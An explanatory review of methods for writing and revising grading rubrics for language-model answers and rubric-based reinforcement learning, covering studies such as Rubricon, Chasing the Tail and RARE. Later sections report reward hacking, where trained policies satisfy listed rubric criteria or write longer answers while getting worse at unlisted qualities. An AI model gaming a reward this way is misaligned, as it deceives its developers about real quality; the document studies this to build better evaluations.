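People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs changes their criteria. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this problem criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They recruited nine people experienced in building products on language models, including software engineers, startup executives and consultants. GPT-3.5 had extracted up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and described each entity in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes to build automatic checks for these outputs using EvalGen, a tool that suggested criteria, collected thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades on individual outputs, and kept the checks that best matched those grades.

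Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing an unexpected kind of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's outputs. For example, two of them had a criterion that the entities must be proper nouns. They first failed any output with an exception, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant wasn't sure whether "Nike" should count when the tweet contained only the hashtag #Nike, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

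Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle all the criteria before judging outputs, and they doubt that more time would have helped. Nine volunteers in one short session are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and the study used GPT-3.5, which made cruder mistakes than current models do. Still, experts who write rubrics probably also discover some criteria only by reading answers. A lawyer may not think of requiring a warning about a filing deadline until she reads an answer that gets the law right but omits the deadline.

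Experts who revise a rubric after reading model answers can make it harder or easier. New criteria usually make it harder, which leaves models more room to improve. But changing a criterion to require that "most" entities be proper nouns, instead of "all", makes the rubric easier, since an output with two proper nouns among three entities now passes.

### From a reviewer's comments to criteria

Experts who can't easily state their criteria often leave comments in the margins of drafts. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, had a language model turn such comments into a rubric. Each criterion describes when to comment and what concern to raise, and comes with examples. The model writes a first version from a set of commented documents and then improves it in rounds:

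1. The model receives a document, a highlighted passage and the current rubric. It predicts the comment on that passage and lists the criteria it used.
2. A judge compares the prediction with the actual comment, scores the match from 0 to 10, and explains the score.
3. The model receives all these comparisons, each paired with the criteria behind it, and rewrites the rubric. It can add a missing criterion, split a broad one, clarify when one applies, or remove a redundant one.

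In one test example, a student wrote in a research proposal that the method needs a lot of computing power. The predicted comment was praise for acknowledging this. The actual reviewer had pointed out that only training needs those resources, and the judge gave the prediction a 3.

After ten rounds, Yoshida and colleagues kept the version that did best on a validation set and tested it on new documents. Of the nine tasks, the table averages six, which cover professional fields such as chemistry and cybersecurity.

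| Task | Who wrote the comments | No rubric | First rubric | Refined rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | a human reviewer | 3.00 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Essays | human reviewers | 7.98 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Medical chats | a language model | 6.62 | 6.72 | 7.31 |
| Six professional fields | a language model | 1.41 | 3.91 | 4.15 |
| All nine tasks | | 2.90 | 4.66 | 4.93 |

Most of the improvement came from the first rubric, mainly in the six professional fields. In those fields, a language model had written the comments from an existing rubric, so there was a clear set of criteria to recover, whereas real reviewers are less systematic. On the research proposals, refinement added 0.21 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.30 between runs, and the test set had only three proposals. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the rubrics, predicted the comments and judged the matches. When DeepSeek V4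 Pro or GPT-5.4 made the predictions instead on three of the tasks, refinement added less than 0.1 points on average.

The changes to the rubrics are more encouraging than the scores. For the research proposals, the rubric grew from five criteria to nine. In one comment, the reviewer had doubted that a student could recruit 50 healthcare and 50 education professionals for a bachelor's thesis. The first rubric listed this as an example of missing detail about methods, but the refined criterion also covers whether a study is feasible. In the six professional fields, a judge rated how well each rubric covered the reference criteria, and the average rose from 8.07 to 9.24 out of 10. The rating for avoiding inappropriate criteria fell from 7.99 to 7.80.

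Whether this would restore headroom depends on which answers the experts comment on. Comments on weak drafts lead mostly to criteria that a strong model already meets. Comments on the best available answers would be more useful, but fewer and subtler. Yoshida and colleagues didn't test comments on those answers.

### Adding and pruning with strong and weak answers

Rubricon, a system from the training-data company Handshake AI, uses a language model to write and revise rubrics and checks the revisions against sample answers. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) recommend that experts always review the result. The same steps could start from an expert's own rubric.

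For each task, Rubricon collects five answers from a strong model (GPT-5.1) and three from a weak one (Llama 3.1 8B). It then calculates for every criterion

strong–weak edge = share of strong-model answers that meet it − share of weak-model answers that meet it

GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics, and Rubricon keeps the one with the highest average edge. The Add stage looks for missing criteria in the four rejected drafts and in the wording of the prompt. It also has the model write deliberately bad answers and adds criteria for defects the rubric doesn't cover. Finally, the model writes an answer meant to satisfy every current criterion, and a reviewer that hasn't seen the rubric lists what the answer still lacks. This last step is the most relevant to headroom because it looks for ways to improve an answer meant to earn full marks.

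The Prune stage then removes any criterion with an edge below −0.10, since weak answers meet it more often than strong ones. It also removes criteria that a language model flags as so shallow that a weak or evasive answer could meet them.

To check the rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked answers from eight other models by Rubricon's rubric and by an expert-written one. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation, and averaged the correlations over four benchmarks, including PRBench and HealthBench.

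| Stage | Rank correlation with expert rubrics | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Selected draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| After adding, round 1 | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| After pruning, round 1 | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| After round 2 | 0.428 | 32.3 |

The best competing method reached 0.393, so revision helps, though 0.428 is still only moderate agreement. In another check, Rubricon's scores agreed with human preferences between two answers 59.8% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the best competitor on that test and 50% for guessing. The standard error is 1.9 points, so the two methods are about equal. This check also leaves out pairs whose scores differ by 0.10 or less, which are about half of all comparisons. Those close cases matter most for a rubric meant to separate strong answers.

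Agreement with expert rubrics has a more basic limitation as a measure of headroom. If an expert's rubric gives two excellent answers the same score, correctly ranking one above the other won't raise a revised rubric's agreement.

Tkachenko and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 1,204 HealthBench prompts and graded it on 500 others with the physicians' rubrics. It scored 0.739 when trained with Rubricon's rubrics as the reward and 0.708 with the competing method's. Training with Rubricon's rubrics also led to higher scores under two other judges. But they didn't train a model with the unrevised draft rubrics as the reward, so it's unclear how much of the advantage came from revision.

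### What pruning removes

One example is a HealthBench question from someone whose friend has eaten peanuts and now has a swollen throat and trouble breathing. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer scores 0.338 on the physicians' rubric, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores 0.208. Claude's answer also scored higher on Rubricon's first draft, by 0.042.

The Add stage then introduced four criteria, one of which penalized stating with certainty that the condition is anaphylaxis. Claude's answer did so, while Gemini's said it "could be anaphylaxis", and this helped put Gemini's answer ahead by 0.024. Pruning removed that criterion and six others, and Claude's answer led again, by 0.056. Over all eight answers, the rank correlation with the physicians' rubric fell from 0.613 to 0.420 after the Add stage, then rose to 0.925 after pruning.

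Only one of the four added criteria was kept. It requires the answer to include that the friend needs urgent medical care even if the symptoms improve. Neither answer does, so the criterion is a good example of real room for improvement.

Removing some of the other criteria is riskier. One of the removed criteria would have penalized an answer for suggesting a drive to the hospital when an ambulance is available. Tkachenko and colleagues argue that future models are unlikely to make the kinds of mistakes that every sample answer avoided. That argument is reasonable for a benchmark, but in training, a policy could start making such a mistake without losing any reward.

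The strong–weak edge is also a poor guide to saturation. A criterion that every answer meets has an edge of 0, so the −0.10 rule keeps it. A criterion that every strong answer meets and every weak answer misses has the highest possible edge, 1, but it can't distinguish one strong answer from another. The rule mainly filters out criteria that weak answers meet more often than strong ones.

Even there, eight answers are a very small sample. Suppose strong-model answers meet a sound criterion 80% of the time and weak-model answers meet it 60% of the time. With five strong answers and three weak ones, the strong models' measured edge will fall below −0.10 by chance about 17% of the time. Experts could avoid deleting many of these sound criteria by looking at each one first.

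### How often experts change criteria

No published study appears to measure how often experts change their own criteria after reading strong answers. The closest evidence comes from *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to support hospital doctors and had four physicians check the rubrics. The physicians first compared answers from several models, then edited rubrics that a language model had written, in 230 case reviews with about 2,500 criteria.

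The physicians considered 89.1% of the criteria relevant, reworded 1.5% and added new ones amounting to 1.2%. But individual physicians differed widely. One orthopaedic surgeon added all 30 new criteria, spread across 17 of 52 cases, and made 33 of the 38 changes in wording. The two family-medicine physicians added and reworded nothing.

So the rate depends heavily on the reviewer. These physicians were also editing rubrics written by a model, and the answers they later graded came from an 8-billion-parameter model. Experts who had written the rubrics themselves might be more reluctant to change them, or might notice more of what they had left out.

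### What can go wrong

An expert who reads a fluent answer may start to treat its strengths as the standard. Criteria based on those strengths don't make the rubric harder, because the model already meets them. *MetaRubric* prints instructions meant to prevent this anchoring, which tell the revising model to use an answer "to identify unclear wording, not to redefine the target". However, the same instructions forbid adding any requirement, so they also prevent the rubric from becoming more demanding.

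Without such limits, revision can make criteria too strict. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), language models repeatedly revised checklists for grading reports in 12 test environments. By the fourth round, one model's checklists contained 13 requirements that a report recommend a fix for the reported problem, up from 1 at the start, and most correct reports failed them. This problem did not occur when the models could only delete checks, and the share of correct reports that passed one set of checklists rose from 97.2% to 100%.

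Tests that a model writes for itself may not reveal that a checklist rejects correct reports. One checklist passed only 5.6% of them. The model wrote 72 test reports with the verdicts it expected, and the judge agreed on at least 71 in every round. Agreement was high because the model had written its good reports to the same mistaken standard. Comparison with labeled correct reports exposed the error. Experts who tighten a rubric should therefore try it on a few answers they already consider excellent.

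An expert may also know less than the model about the question. In OpenAI's comparison, a panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies above those of other physicians, so many doctors may find nothing to add to a strong medical answer even if it contains a mistake. Adding reviewers helps if each has some chance of noticing the mistake. If that chance is 20%, at least one of three independent reviewers will notice it 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). If the mistake concerns something none of them has learned, adding reviewers of the same kind won't help.

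Extra information can make up for some of this. Nagar and colleagues gave the rubric-writing model the rest of each patient's hospital record, which the answering model never sees. The rubric writer could then base a criterion on the drug or procedure the care team chose next. A few criteria were based too literally on later events and would have penalized answers that were reasonable at the time. The team's choice also may not have been the best, although the patients were selected because they did well afterwards.

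Experts also disagree about what makes an answer better. One surgeon in the same study wanted a model to list every possible diagnosis, because "missing something is medical negligence". A family-medicine physician wanted the main point first and fewer tests. If each revised the rubric alone, the same long answer could gain points under one version and lose them under the other. Joint adjudication, like the three-phase process behind HealthBench Professional, can settle such conflicts, but it may favour uncontroversial criteria that strong models already meet.

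*APTER* (2026) describes a procedure in which experts who disagree with the judge first decide whether the answer is bad, the judge made a mistake, the rubric for that prompt is flawed, or the general criteria behind the rubric are flawed. Only the last two cases call for a revision. Keeping grading and revising separate probably also helps. A participant in *iRULER* (2026), where people refined their own essay rubrics as they used them, said that judging the rubric and the essay at once "felt like my brain was splitting in two".

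### Comparing scores across versions

Revising criteria changes scores even when the answers stay the same. Suppose a tenant asks how to get a deposit back, and the rubric's positive weights add up to 20. An old model's answer earns 18 points. After reading several strong answers, experts revise a 4-point criterion that required only a mention of the landlord's duty to explain deductions. It now also requires the deadline, which the old answer doesn't give. The experts also add a 5-point criterion about what to do if the landlord misses the deadline.

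| | Original rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's answer | 18 ÷ 20 = 0.90 | 14 ÷ 25 = 0.56 |
| New model's answer | 20 ÷ 20 = 1.00 | 20 ÷ 25 = 0.80 |

If a leaderboard kept the old model's 0.90 from the original rubric and added the new model's 0.80 from the revised one, it would show a decline. When both answers are graded on the revised rubric, the new model leads by 0.24, more than twice its lead on the original. Evaluators can see that the revision worked only if they grade the old answer again.

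A benchmark's owners can do this only if they kept the old answers, and they should use the same judge for both models. If the judge grades each criterion separately, as in HealthBench, it needs to grade only the new and changed criteria, because the earlier verdicts on the others remain valid.

Grading the same answer under the old and new criteria is also a good way to test the revision. In *RubricArmor* (2026), the reviewing model receives an answer with a confirmed defect and both verdicts. It approves the revision only if a justified change to the criteria catches that defect, so a lower score alone isn't enough, and it rejects changes that would exclude valid answers.

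Comparisons between models can still be unfair after regrading. If experts revise a rubric after reading answers from only one developer's models, the new criteria target those models' weaknesses, much as a hard subset of prompts disadvantages the models used to select it. Experts can reduce this effect by reading answers from several developers' models.

Revising the rubric halfway through a training run would lower the average reward, from 0.90 to 0.56 in the tenant example, without any change in the policy. GRPO's comparisons would remain fair as long as each group of answers is graded with the same version, because GRPO compares answers only within a group. But a developer watching the reward curve could mistake the drop for a collapse, or miss a real one. *APTER*'s procedure avoids some of this confusion by keeping the general criteria fixed within each training run and using the experts'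 feedback in later rounds. A developer who wants to revise during a run could grade a fixed set of test prompts with an unchanged rubric throughout, though that rubric may saturate before the run ends.

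## Chasing the Tail: new criteria from comparing the two best answers

When revising a rubric, the choice of answers to read may matter as much as reading them carefully. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues argue that the most useful comparison is between the two best answers available. In their training experiment, a language model writes all the criteria, but an expert could make the same comparisons.

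### Why mistakes about the best answers do the most damage

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. A number β sets the size of the penalty. The ideal solution has a known form:

probability of an answer after training ∝ probability before training × exp(reward ÷ β)

Training therefore reweights answers the starting policy could already give. A smaller β tilts the weights more steeply toward high rewards.

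Zhang and colleagues then assume that the true quality of the starting policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. This amounts to measuring quality by percentile, so an answer at 0.9 is better than 90% of what the starting policy writes for that prompt. The reward used in training, such as a rubric score, may put the answers in the wrong order, but they assume that it has the same even spread. If g(u) is the true quality of an answer that the reward scores at u, their theorem gives

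average true quality after training = ∫₀¹ g(u) × exp(u ÷ β) du ÷ [β × (exp(1 ÷ β) − 1)]

The theorem also shows that the policy drifts equally far whether or not the order is right, and that a wrong order changes only the quality. Because exp(u ÷ β) grows quickly with u, mistakes about high-scoring answers affect quality much more than mistakes about low-scoring ones.

At β = 0.2, the share of the new probability that goes to the top-scoring tenth of answers is

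(e⁵ − e⁴·⁵) ÷ (e⁵ − 1) = 58.4 ÷ 147.4 = 40%

The lowest-scoring tenth gets 0.4%. The next table applies the theorem to rewards that rank some of the answers in reverse order. Its figures are average percentiles, with the untrained policy at 50.

| Answers ranked in reverse | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 (stronger training) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 95.0 |
| Worst tenth | 80.7 | 95.0 |
| Best tenth | 80.3 | 92.3 |
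| Worst half | 79.2 | 95.0 |
| Best half | 63.2 | 55.0 |

When the reward misranks the worst half of answers, stronger training makes the mistake irrelevant, because the policy stops giving those answers. When it misranks the best half, quality first rises from 50 to 63.2 and then falls to 55.0 while the reward keeps rising, which is called over-optimization.

A small error at the top does only modest damage, though. Reversing the order of the best tenth of answers loses less than half a point at β = 0.2, because every answer in that tenth is good by the starting policy's standards.

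A rubric is also more likely to give the best answers the same score than to rank them in reverse, and the theorem doesn't cover ties. If the best tenth all tie, the reward doesn't favor any of them over the others, so even unlimited training leaves the policy at an average of the 95th percentile. The loss can still be large, because percentiles don't measure how much better one answer is than another. On a task where one answer in a thousand is right, nearly all the value lies above the 95th percentile.

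### Breaking a tie

The method, which Zhang and colleagues call refinement through differentiation, works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from the prompt alone and gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 3.
2. A judge scores a pool of candidate answers with the current rubric.
3. GPT-4.1 receives the two highest-scoring answers along with the rubric. It looks for what separates them and rewrites the rubric accordingly, by adding, rewording, splitting or deleting criteria.
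4. The judge scores the whole pool again with the new rubric, which may bring a different pair to the top, and the process repeats.

The instructions for rewriting don't say which answer is better. GPT-4.1 has to decide for itself which differences are merits.

In a medical example, a young girl has had repeated pain at the inner corner of her eye and has long used decongestants. She now has chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose cavernous sinus thrombosis, an infected clot in a vein behind the eye, and each scores 18 out of 20 on the initial rubric. Only one calls for an urgent scan. The refined rubric gives 2 points for saying that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis and 1 point for noting that other cranial nerves may be affected. The scores become 25 and 22 out of 27.

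As fractions of full marks, both answers scored 0.90 before the revision, and they score 0.93 and 0.81 after it. The revision separated the two good answers but did not make the rubric harder for the better one. GPT-4.1's instructions include a rule of thumb that a model should fail about half of the criteria, but these two answers fail one and three of the twelve.

The imaging criterion is a sensible addition, but some verdicts on the other criteria look doubtful. As printed, the winning answer never mentions the pain near the eye or the decongestants, yet it gets 3 points for linking them to an infection. It also gets 1 point for the criterion on other nerves, although it names only one. Without those 4 points, it would score 21 and lose. The printed answers may have been shortened, which would explain the mismatch. Still, a few lenient verdicts could easily outweigh a new 2-point criterion.

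### What training gained

Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on three sets of 5,000 prompts. One set came from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, another was a hand-picked general set, and the third contained medical questions. GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics during training.

The candidate answers came from different models in different runs. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pool for the "great and diverse" version came from 16 frontier models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1.

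The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, the finished model Qwen released from the same base. Each test used 1,000 new prompts.

| Training | Win rate, hand-picked | Win rate, LMArena | Win rate, medical | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 4.1% | 10.8% | 0.172 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.9% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 0.300 |
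| Initial rubrics | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined on one good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined on one great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined on four great pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined on four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

In medicine, training with the initial rubrics raised the HealthBench score by 0.128 over the untrained model. Four rounds of refinement on great and diverse pairs added another 0.051, making the gain 40% larger. Without refinement, rubric training did no better on HealthBench than supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and it had a lower win rate on medical questions.

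The gains on general prompts were smaller, 8.4 points on the hand-picked set and 5.4 on LMArena. The benefit of using diverse answers is less certain than the benefit of using strong ones. Diversity added 3.0 points to the medical win rate, which is within the margin of error of about ±4 points for a difference measured on 1,000 prompts, and it added only 1.0 and 0.4 points on the general sets. The 0.017 gain on HealthBench is better evidence that diversity helps.

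The method revises rubrics and keeps the prompts, so it doesn't introduce selection skew of its own. The hand-picked set is still narrow, because Zhang and colleagues left out creative writing, trivia and technical questions to ensure that one answer to each prompt could be objectively better than another.

### Accuracy among strong answers

To find out why refinement helped, Zhang and colleagues checked how often the rubric score agreed with GPT-4.1's choice between two answers. They used pairs from the finished Qwen3-8B to represent the high-reward region and pairs from the untrained base model for the low-reward region. They counted ties as errors.

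| Rubric | Strong pairs | Weak pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Refinement with four great pairs raised accuracy by 8.9 points on strong pairs and 2.7 on weak ones, so it helped most where the theory predicts. But the gains are hard to interpret because ties count as errors. If a fifth of the strong pairs had tied at first and the new criteria had broken those ties at random, accuracy would have risen by 10 points even if the new distinctions had nothing to do with quality. Some of the distinctions must be real, because random ones wouldn't have improved the trained policy, but the accuracy figures can't show how many.

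The great and diverse rubrics were also slightly less accurate on strong pairs than the great rubrics, yet they trained the better policy. The 1.3-point difference is within the noise. Pairs from Qwen3-8B may also be a poor stand-in for the answers that matter in the theorem, which are the best ones the starting policy can give.

Refinement delayed over-optimization but didn't prevent it. In longer runs on medical prompts, the reward rose at a similar rate with every rubric. The win rate started falling rapidly after about 60 training steps with the initial rubrics or those refined on a single pair, while the decline began after about 160 steps with iterative refinement on diverse answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and decline for rubric rewards on tasks outside the training domain. Its remedy is to leave the rubric as written and score a random selection of the criteria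 each time.

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 describe how the refined medical rubrics differed from the initial ones, then grouped the changes into 21 types. Great answers accounted for most of the changes that split a complex criterion into parts (55.9%, against 44.1% for good answers) or set explicit limits on a criterion's scope (58.9%). Good answers accounted for most of the changes that corrected errors (67.2%), removed redundant criteria (58.4%) or added penalties (56.5%). This makes sense because weaker answers contain more obvious mistakes to penalize.

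Most of these differences are small, however. The most common change by far, at 16.7% of the total, was to require an explicit statement or justification, and it came about equally often from both kinds of answers. A policy can meet such criteria by writing more.

### GPT-4.1 as writer and judge

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the answers to determine win rates. Zhang and colleagues chose this deliberately, so that disagreements between the rubric writer and a different judge wouldn't obscure the effect of the candidate answers. This is a fair way to compare pools of answers, but it probably exaggerates the benefit of the method as a whole, because a policy trained on GPT-4.1's rubrics has an advantage when GPT-4.1 is the judge.

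Chasing the Tail's comparison of rubrics with learned reward models shows that a win rate can be misleading. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs of answers, with GPT-4.1 marking the better answer in each pair, and used it in place of a rubric.

| Source of the reward for medical training | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, pairs from the base model | 26.8% | 0.304 |
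| Reward model, pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Reward model, both kinds of pairs | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubrics refined on four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Adding Gemini's answers to the base model's raised the win rate by 3.9 points but did not improve the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward model had learned superficial features that a language-model judge favors. The refined rubrics raised both scores, so they show no sign of this problem. They also benefited more from strong answers than the reward model did, although other teams have trained reward models successfully on far more data, up to 20 million samples.

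HealthBench is the more independent test, since physicians wrote its criteria, though longer answers may account for some of the gain.

One advantage of the win rate over HealthBench is that the judge doesn't see a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trained policy that beat its base model when strong judges used the rubric but lost when the same class of judges compared the answers without one. The policy had met the listed criteria while getting worse at things the rubric left out, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness. Zhang and colleagues' policies did improve when judged without a rubric, at least until over-optimization began.

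Comparing excellent answers may not protect against failures like these for long. Gemini and GPT-5 rarely pad an answer or invent a fact the way a small policy might after hundreds of training steps, so GPT-4.1 is unlikely to write criteria against padding or invented facts when it compares their answers.

### Two re-runs by other teams

*Chasing the Tail* appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and two other teams have since used its method as a baseline. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics help a judge pick the better of two answers. They used JudgeBench, which has 350 difficult pairs written by GPT-4o, and PPE, which has about 10,200 pairs with human preferences. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and judged the answers.

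| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Refined by comparing the top two | 67.6% | 66.4% |
| Shen and colleagues' own method | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Nearly all the improvement over prompt-only rubrics came from showing GPT-4o some sample answers. Comparing the top two added 0.8 points on JudgeBench (about three pairs) and 1.7 on PPE, where the result was still slightly worse than using no rubric. Zhang and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate these effects, because their initial rubrics came from the prompt alone. Part of the gain they attribute to comparing great answers may come from just seeing them.

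This was a harder test of the method in one respect, because the samples came from two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, instead of sixteen. Shen and colleagues also trained two small policies. The reward rose by only about 10% to 20% before levelling off with the top-two method, compared with up to 160% with their own rubrics. Those percentages aren't comparable, because each policy's reward came from a different rubric. A policy that goes from 0.20 to 0.52 on a hard rubric improves by 160%, while one that goes from 0.80 to 0.92 on an easy rubric improves by 15%. Shen and colleagues split any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers meet, so their rubrics probably start out hard.

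Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, got a more favourable result. Averaged over nine sets of answer pairs, prompt-only rubrics picked the better answer 71.1% of the time and the top-two method 76.0%, the best of the eight existing methods they tried. Shen and colleagues' method, in a version with equal weights, reached only 71.6%. So the two re-runs disagree about which of these methods is better, and in each of them the team's own new method came first. (Yang and colleagues' own reached 79.2%.)

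Yang and colleagues also trained three policies of 3 to 7 billion parameters on everyday chat prompts. Each policy did better on all five measures with the top-two rubrics than with prompt-only rubrics, though often by a point or less. This is the best independent evidence that the method helps in training.

Their results also suggest how much length can contribute to a higher score. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares chatbot answers, the 7-billion-parameter policy scored 35.5 with prompt-only rubrics and 46.4 with the top-two method. After the test's correction for length, the scores were 31.9 and 35.7, so the advantage shrank from about 11 points to about 4. Zhang and colleagues told their judge to ignore length but didn't report a length-corrected win rate.

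The main criticism in *Rubrics on Trial* is that the top-two method can add unnecessary criteria. Suppose a question asks which of three numbers is prime, and the better answer checks the options in two steps. A criterion that requires two steps would distinguish the two answers, but an answer that explains the correct choice in one step is just as good. Two strong answers always differ in some way, and the method doesn't test whether a difference matters before adding it to the rubric.

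Yang and colleagues add such a test. A model writes the best answer it can that violates the proposed criterion, then edits that answer just enough to meet the criterion. If a judge doesn't prefer the edited version, the method rejects the criterion. Dropping this step lowered the method's accuracy from 79.2% to 76.1%.

Reading a new rubric is a poor substitute for comparing answers written to fit it. When Yang and colleagues added a plausible but harmful criterion to HealthBench rubrics, a language model that compared the original and altered texts identified the better rubric 40% of the time. Comparing answers written to fit each rubric raised this to 91%. Experts might do better than 40% from the texts alone, but they could use the same test. An expert who wants to require a mention of other cranial nerves could take an excellent answer that lacks one, add it, and ask a colleague whether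 the answer has improved.

### When the policy is the strongest model

The policy Zhang and colleagues trained was much weaker than the models that supplied the candidate answers. Even after the best training run, it lost to Qwen3-8B on about two thirds of the medical prompts, and those models were far stronger than Qwen3-8B. A company training the strongest model available has no better model to supply candidate answers.

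Other developers' models can partly fill the gap, because the strongest model overall doesn't give the best answer to every prompt. In the last round of refinement, Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the largest share of top answers, at 13.6%, compared with the 6.3% expected from each of sixteen equally good models. But these answers were selected using the rubric. If the rubric didn't distinguish well between strong answers, the selections would have been spread across many models anyway.

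The two answers can also be the policy's own best. If quality is evenly spread, as in the theorem, the best two of 16 answers will on average be at the 94th and 88th percentiles. It takes 69 samples to have an even chance of getting an answer in the top 1%. Someone also has to identify that answer, which isn't possible with a rubric that gives many good answers the same score. Zhang and colleagues mention longer reasoning and rewriting as other ways to get strong answers, but their main experiments use answers from other models.

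Shen and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4o as the rubric writer, varying where the sample answers came from. Their results suggest that a model's own answers are much less useful than another strong model's.

| Source of the sample answers | JudgeBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% |

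GPT-4o's own answers gave well under half the benefit of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini is both a different model and a stronger one, so it isn't clear which matters more. If being different matters more, a frontier developer could use a rival's model of about equal strength. If strength matters more, the method will become less useful as a policy approaches the frontier.

*RuACT* refines saturated criteria without using stronger answers, and chooses among the refinements by testing them on the policy's own answers. On new answers from a 4-billion-parameter policy, this raised the spread of rewards within a group by 10% to 11%, which is a small gain. Rezaei and colleagues also use no stronger answers. During training, they compare the policy's answers with those of an earlier version of it and add criteria based on the differences.

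Experts may be able to help even when they can't write a better answer than the model, because recognizing the better of two answers is often easier than producing it. A physician who would have forgotten the urgent scan may still see at once why the answer that includes it is better. This works only if at least one of the answers contains the improvement. If every model omits the same important step, more rounds of comparison won't reveal it, and only someone who already knows about it can add it to the rubric.

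## RARE and EvoRubrics: replacing exhausted criteria and training the rubric writer

A rubric refined by comparing the two best answers stays fixed once training begins, so it can still stop separating the policy's answers partway through a run. RARE (October 2026) and EvoRubrics (June 2026) change the criteria while the policy learns. RARE replaces individual criteria that no longer separate answers, and EvoRubrics trains a second model to write the whole rubric. In both training experiments, a language model writes the new criteria without an expert checking them.

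### How RARE replaces a criterion

Tian and colleagues replace a criterion only when all eight answers in a GRPO group earn full marks on it. A criterion that all eight answers fail stays, because it may describe something the policy has yet to learn. Most criteria have several score levels, so an answer can earn partial credit. Each time a prompt comes up in training, the method works as follows:

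1. The judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, scores the eight answers with the current rubric.
2. If any criteria are saturated, GPT-5.4 reads the answers and their scores and replaces up to three of those criteria. Each new criterion has to describe a difference in quality that the remaining criteria miss, without using details from any one answer.
3. The judge scores the same eight answers on the new criteria. All other criteria keep their wording and their scores.
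4. GRPO updates the policy using the combined scores, and the revised rubric is ready for the next time the prompt comes up.

A new criterion is worth as many points as the old one, so the rubric's total never changes.

In one example, all eight scripts for a short video got full marks for including the elements the user asked for. The replacement criterion is whether the story explains its events. One script still gets full marks because its final reveal explains the earlier clues. Another gets zero because it reveals that its ghost is a fear of failure, which leaves the supernatural events unexplained. Two scripts with incomplete explanations get partial credit.

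The table applies this replacement to those four scripts, as if they were the whole group. The point values and the scores on the other criteria are invented.

| Script | Other criteria (of 8) | Old criterion (of 2) | Relative reward before | New criterion (of 2) | Relative reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal explains the clues | 5 | 2 | −1 | 2 | +1 |
| Incomplete explanation, A | 6 | 2 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
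| Incomplete explanation, B | 5 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Ghost is a fear of failure | 6 | 2 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The spread in total scores is unchanged, but training now favours the script that explains its clues over the one that doesn't. A new criterion can also cancel an existing difference. If those two scripts had scored 5 and 7 on the other criteria, the replacement would have left them tied.

### Results on video scripts

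To build the training set, Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstructed scripts from 930 videos, and GPT-5.4 turned each script into several possible user requests. Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 5,393 of these requests, with separate policies for 2D animation, 3D and stop-motion animation, and live action. GPT-5.4 then graded scripts for 596 new requests on twelve fixed measures, such as causal logic and pacing. Each score is an average over four training runs, on a scale from 0 to 100.

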